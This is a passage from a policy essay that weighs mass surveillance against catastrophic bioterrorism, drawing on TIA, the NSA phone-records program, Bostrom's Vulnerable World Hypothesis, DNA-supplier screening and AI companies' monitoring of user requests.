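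Defenders of data mining answer that broad limits stop useful work. City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* quotes an anonymous computer security entrepreneur who said that officials were avoiding perfectly legal uses of data because "people don't want to lose their jobs". His claim is hard to check because it concerns searches that never took place. Manhattan Institute's *Privacy Paranoia* argued that even a simple program could have identified most of the September 11 hijackers. Investigators could have linked several of them through shared addresses and telephone numbers, but that search starts from known suspects, and the main proposals to restrict data mining would still allow such searches.

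A complete ban on government purchases of data could block some biological investigations. Suppose officials find an unusual piece of laboratory equipment at an abandoned site and want to see everyone who bought the same model. Without a suspect, they might not be able to get an ordinary warrant for all the sales records, and the ban would stop them from buying the records. Congress could avoid this by letting a court approve a search limited to one product and a few months. The ban would still leave DNA suppliers and AI companies free to check their own customers, so it would block little of the detection described so far.

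### When one person could cause mass death

Nick Bostrom makes a philosophical case for much more monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be "black", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not ban the ingredients, and some people would use the bomb whatever the punishment.

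A biological weapon could be harder to make than that and still cross his threshold, because one attack could do far more damage. If five semi-skilled people could make a pathogen in a year, and a single release would kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years unless states could stop nearly every such group. That would require preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to catch people as they prepare. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones, with AI interpreting the recordings and alerting human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. TIA, by contrast, would have searched only existing records.

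People often leave out Bostrom's qualifications. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations that he does not assess. He also limits his case to surveillance for stopping acts that almost everyone condemns. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

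Whether AI has brought the world near this point is disputed. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's warning that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it", but adds that the evidence behind such warnings is limited. The trial of novices with mid-2025 models found little benefit, though models have improved greatly since. Helping someone through one difficult step also falls far short of Bostrom's threshold, which requires that a small team be able to carry out the whole project. Robin Hanson, who helped design PAM, doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much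 on governance (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

If the threshold were reached, monitoring would have to work almost perfectly. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let each attacker kill a million people or a billion, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom treats each tenfold range of that number as about equally likely. Suppose the number is between 1 and 1,000, and 1,000 people are willing to attack. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent disaster only if more than 500 were needed, which has a 10 percent chance. By the same calculation, surveillance that stopped nine attackers in ten would cut the risk by a third, and stopping 99 in 100 would cut it by two-thirds.

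The historical record gives little reason to expect such reliability. The phone-records program uncovered no plots in the seven years that PCLOB reviewed, and TIA's pattern search was only tested in simulations. Both were far less intrusive than the system Bostrom imagines, so their failures do not prove that his would fail. But they undermine any argument that uses his extreme case to justify modest programs, since a modest program would bring some of the dangers of surveillance and very little of the protection.

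False alarms would be a problem even if the public were frightened enough to tolerate many of them. Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of several cities, people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier illustration of a TIA-style search, the software flagged about a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Jailing everyone it flagged would exceed even Bostrom's ratio, so investigators would still have to clear most of them.

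The other great danger is abuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance, which used to limit what a repressive government could do. The United States has a precedent from the Vietnam War, when an Army program with about 1,500 agents kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists, according to Just Security. A system that can recognize bomb-making can also recognize people planning a demonstration, so Bostrom's limit of monitoring to nearly universal taboos would depend on the people in charge to respect it.

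Bostrom accepts that his system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of repression that a later government would only need to switch on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one during a crisis, which resembles Taipale's case for open research. TIA's history is not a test of this argument, because DARPA set up the program's office during a crisis, four months after the September 11 attacks. The NSA's phone program is an example of the crisis project he fears, but nobody knows whether a better system in the 1990s would have prevented it or only given the NSA better tools.

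Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism drives some people to want civilization's destruction. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. By the arithmetic above, a system that stopped half of all willing attackers but also doubled their number would have no net benefit. The objection is plausible, but Ćirković supports it only with a novel and some scholarship on totalitarian movements, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

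### Watching materials instead of populations

Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures that don't depend on his more drastic assumptions. Governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and require suppliers to know their customers. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine that makes it.

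The advantage of checking a small group instead of everyone is largely statistical. Suppose a country of 300 million has ten plotters who must all order synthetic DNA, and 100,000 legitimate customers order it too. A check catches nine of the ten plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If officials check the whole country, they get about 3 million false alarms, and only about one alarm in 330,000 is correct. If they check only the customers, they get about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 112 is correct. At a day per case, five people could investigate all of those alarms in a year, and most of the population would never be checked.

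TIA may have begun with a related idea. According to the National Research Council, by some informed accounts the plan was to protect a few important American targets so well that terrorists would have to attack in particular ways, which would leave software fewer signs to look for. Controls on materials also narrow the search if an attacker cannot avoid them.

That condition is hard to meet. Some DNA suppliers do not belong to the main screening consortium, and Harvard's Belfer Center warned that attackers could exploit weak providers. Benchtop machines that make DNA could let some users bypass suppliers. Screening also could not stop the homemade nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, because nobody can control glass and batteries. Checks on customers also tend to clear insiders. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefense scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would have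 passed most of these checks.

Governments must also know which materials and techniques to control. Ćirković proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another so that experts can find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. But warnings can spread dangerous knowledge. In Bostrom's account, the physicist Leo Szilard could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions without explaining the danger, and each explanation spread the idea. A detailed public map of biological dangers would help attackers as well as defenders, so its makers would have to keep parts of it secret, and outsiders could then check less of their work.

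These weaknesses are reasons to combine controls on materials with other defenses, including outbreak detection, which does not depend on recognizing the attacker. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) recommended several layers of defense, from supply chains to preparedness, and complained that responsibility was split among agencies, jurisdictions and private companies. A layered system can tolerate a weak supplier or a missed order, but only if somebody is responsible for noticing these failures.

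### How far the old cases resemble the new ones

Recent writers have mostly used this history to criticize government surveillance. Just Security compares TIA with the phone records, and EPIC's 2025 paper, which retells the story of TIA, is about federal data mining. An AI company searching its own users' conversations for weapons work differs from TIA in several ways.

| Feature | TIA as planned | An AI company's misuse monitoring | Effect on the case for monitoring |
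|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Banks, airlines, shops and government agencies | The company that runs the model | Stronger, but only for that company's users |
| The signal | Ordinary purchases and travel | Users' own requests | Stronger |
| Past examples | A few attacks, chiefly September 11 | No confirmed weapons plot published by Anthropic or OpenAI | Little changed |
| Harm of one miss | Thousands of deaths | Possibly millions | Stronger, if monitoring can find plots |
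| Who oversees it | Congress, courts and inspectors general | Mainly the company itself | Weaker |

Who holds the data matters because much of the dispute over TIA concerned access. The National Research Council observed that companies had already collected the records, so the privacy questions arose when the government wanted to use them. An AI company can search its own records without giving the government anything until it makes a referral. But it sees only activity on its own service, and a plotter who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any company.

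The best reason to expect better results from AI monitoring is that a request to a chatbot can reveal far more than the kind of evidence that inspired TIA. According to the Council, the example behind TIA was what investigators learned about the hijackers after the attacks. They had taken flying lessons but were interested in level flight, not takeoff or landing. They had also bought one-way tickets late with cash and received foreign deposits. None of these acts was illegal on its own. A chatbot request still does not reveal a motive, as Anthropic's five cases of working scientists showed.

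Monitoring for AI-enabled catastrophe has nearly the same shortage of past examples as TIA had. As with TIA, experts can invent cases to train the software on, but these train it to recognize dangerous requests rather than dangerous people.

Greater potential harm justifies more false alarms and more expense for each real plot found. If an attack could kill a thousand times as many people, society might reasonably accept a thousand times as many wasted investigations to stop it. But higher stakes do not make a detector more accurate. The phone-records program would have been no more useful against a pandemic plot if the plotters had never phoned a known suspect.

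Ball (2026), who reported on the Snowden documents for the *Guardian*, gives another reason to discount the old failures. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* argues that the NSA collected far more than it could analyze at the time, and that AI has now removed this limit. He is right about the labor, since language models can read millions of messages that no analyst would have opened. But PCLOB found that the phone records mostly duplicated what the FBI already knew, and faster reading would not have changed that. AI should help most where the evidence is in what people wrote or said and too few people were available to read it, and least where the plotters left no useful record.

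Oversight of AI companies' monitoring is weaker than oversight of TIA was. Congress could end TIA by cutting off its money, but an AI company pays for its own monitoring, so legislators would have to pass a law to change it. The people who set the rules at a company also decide which results to publish. Intelligence agencies that use AI are no easier to examine. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that they process data with AI almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts them from many of its rules. Customers can move to another service, which Americans could not have done under TIA, but a plotter can move too.
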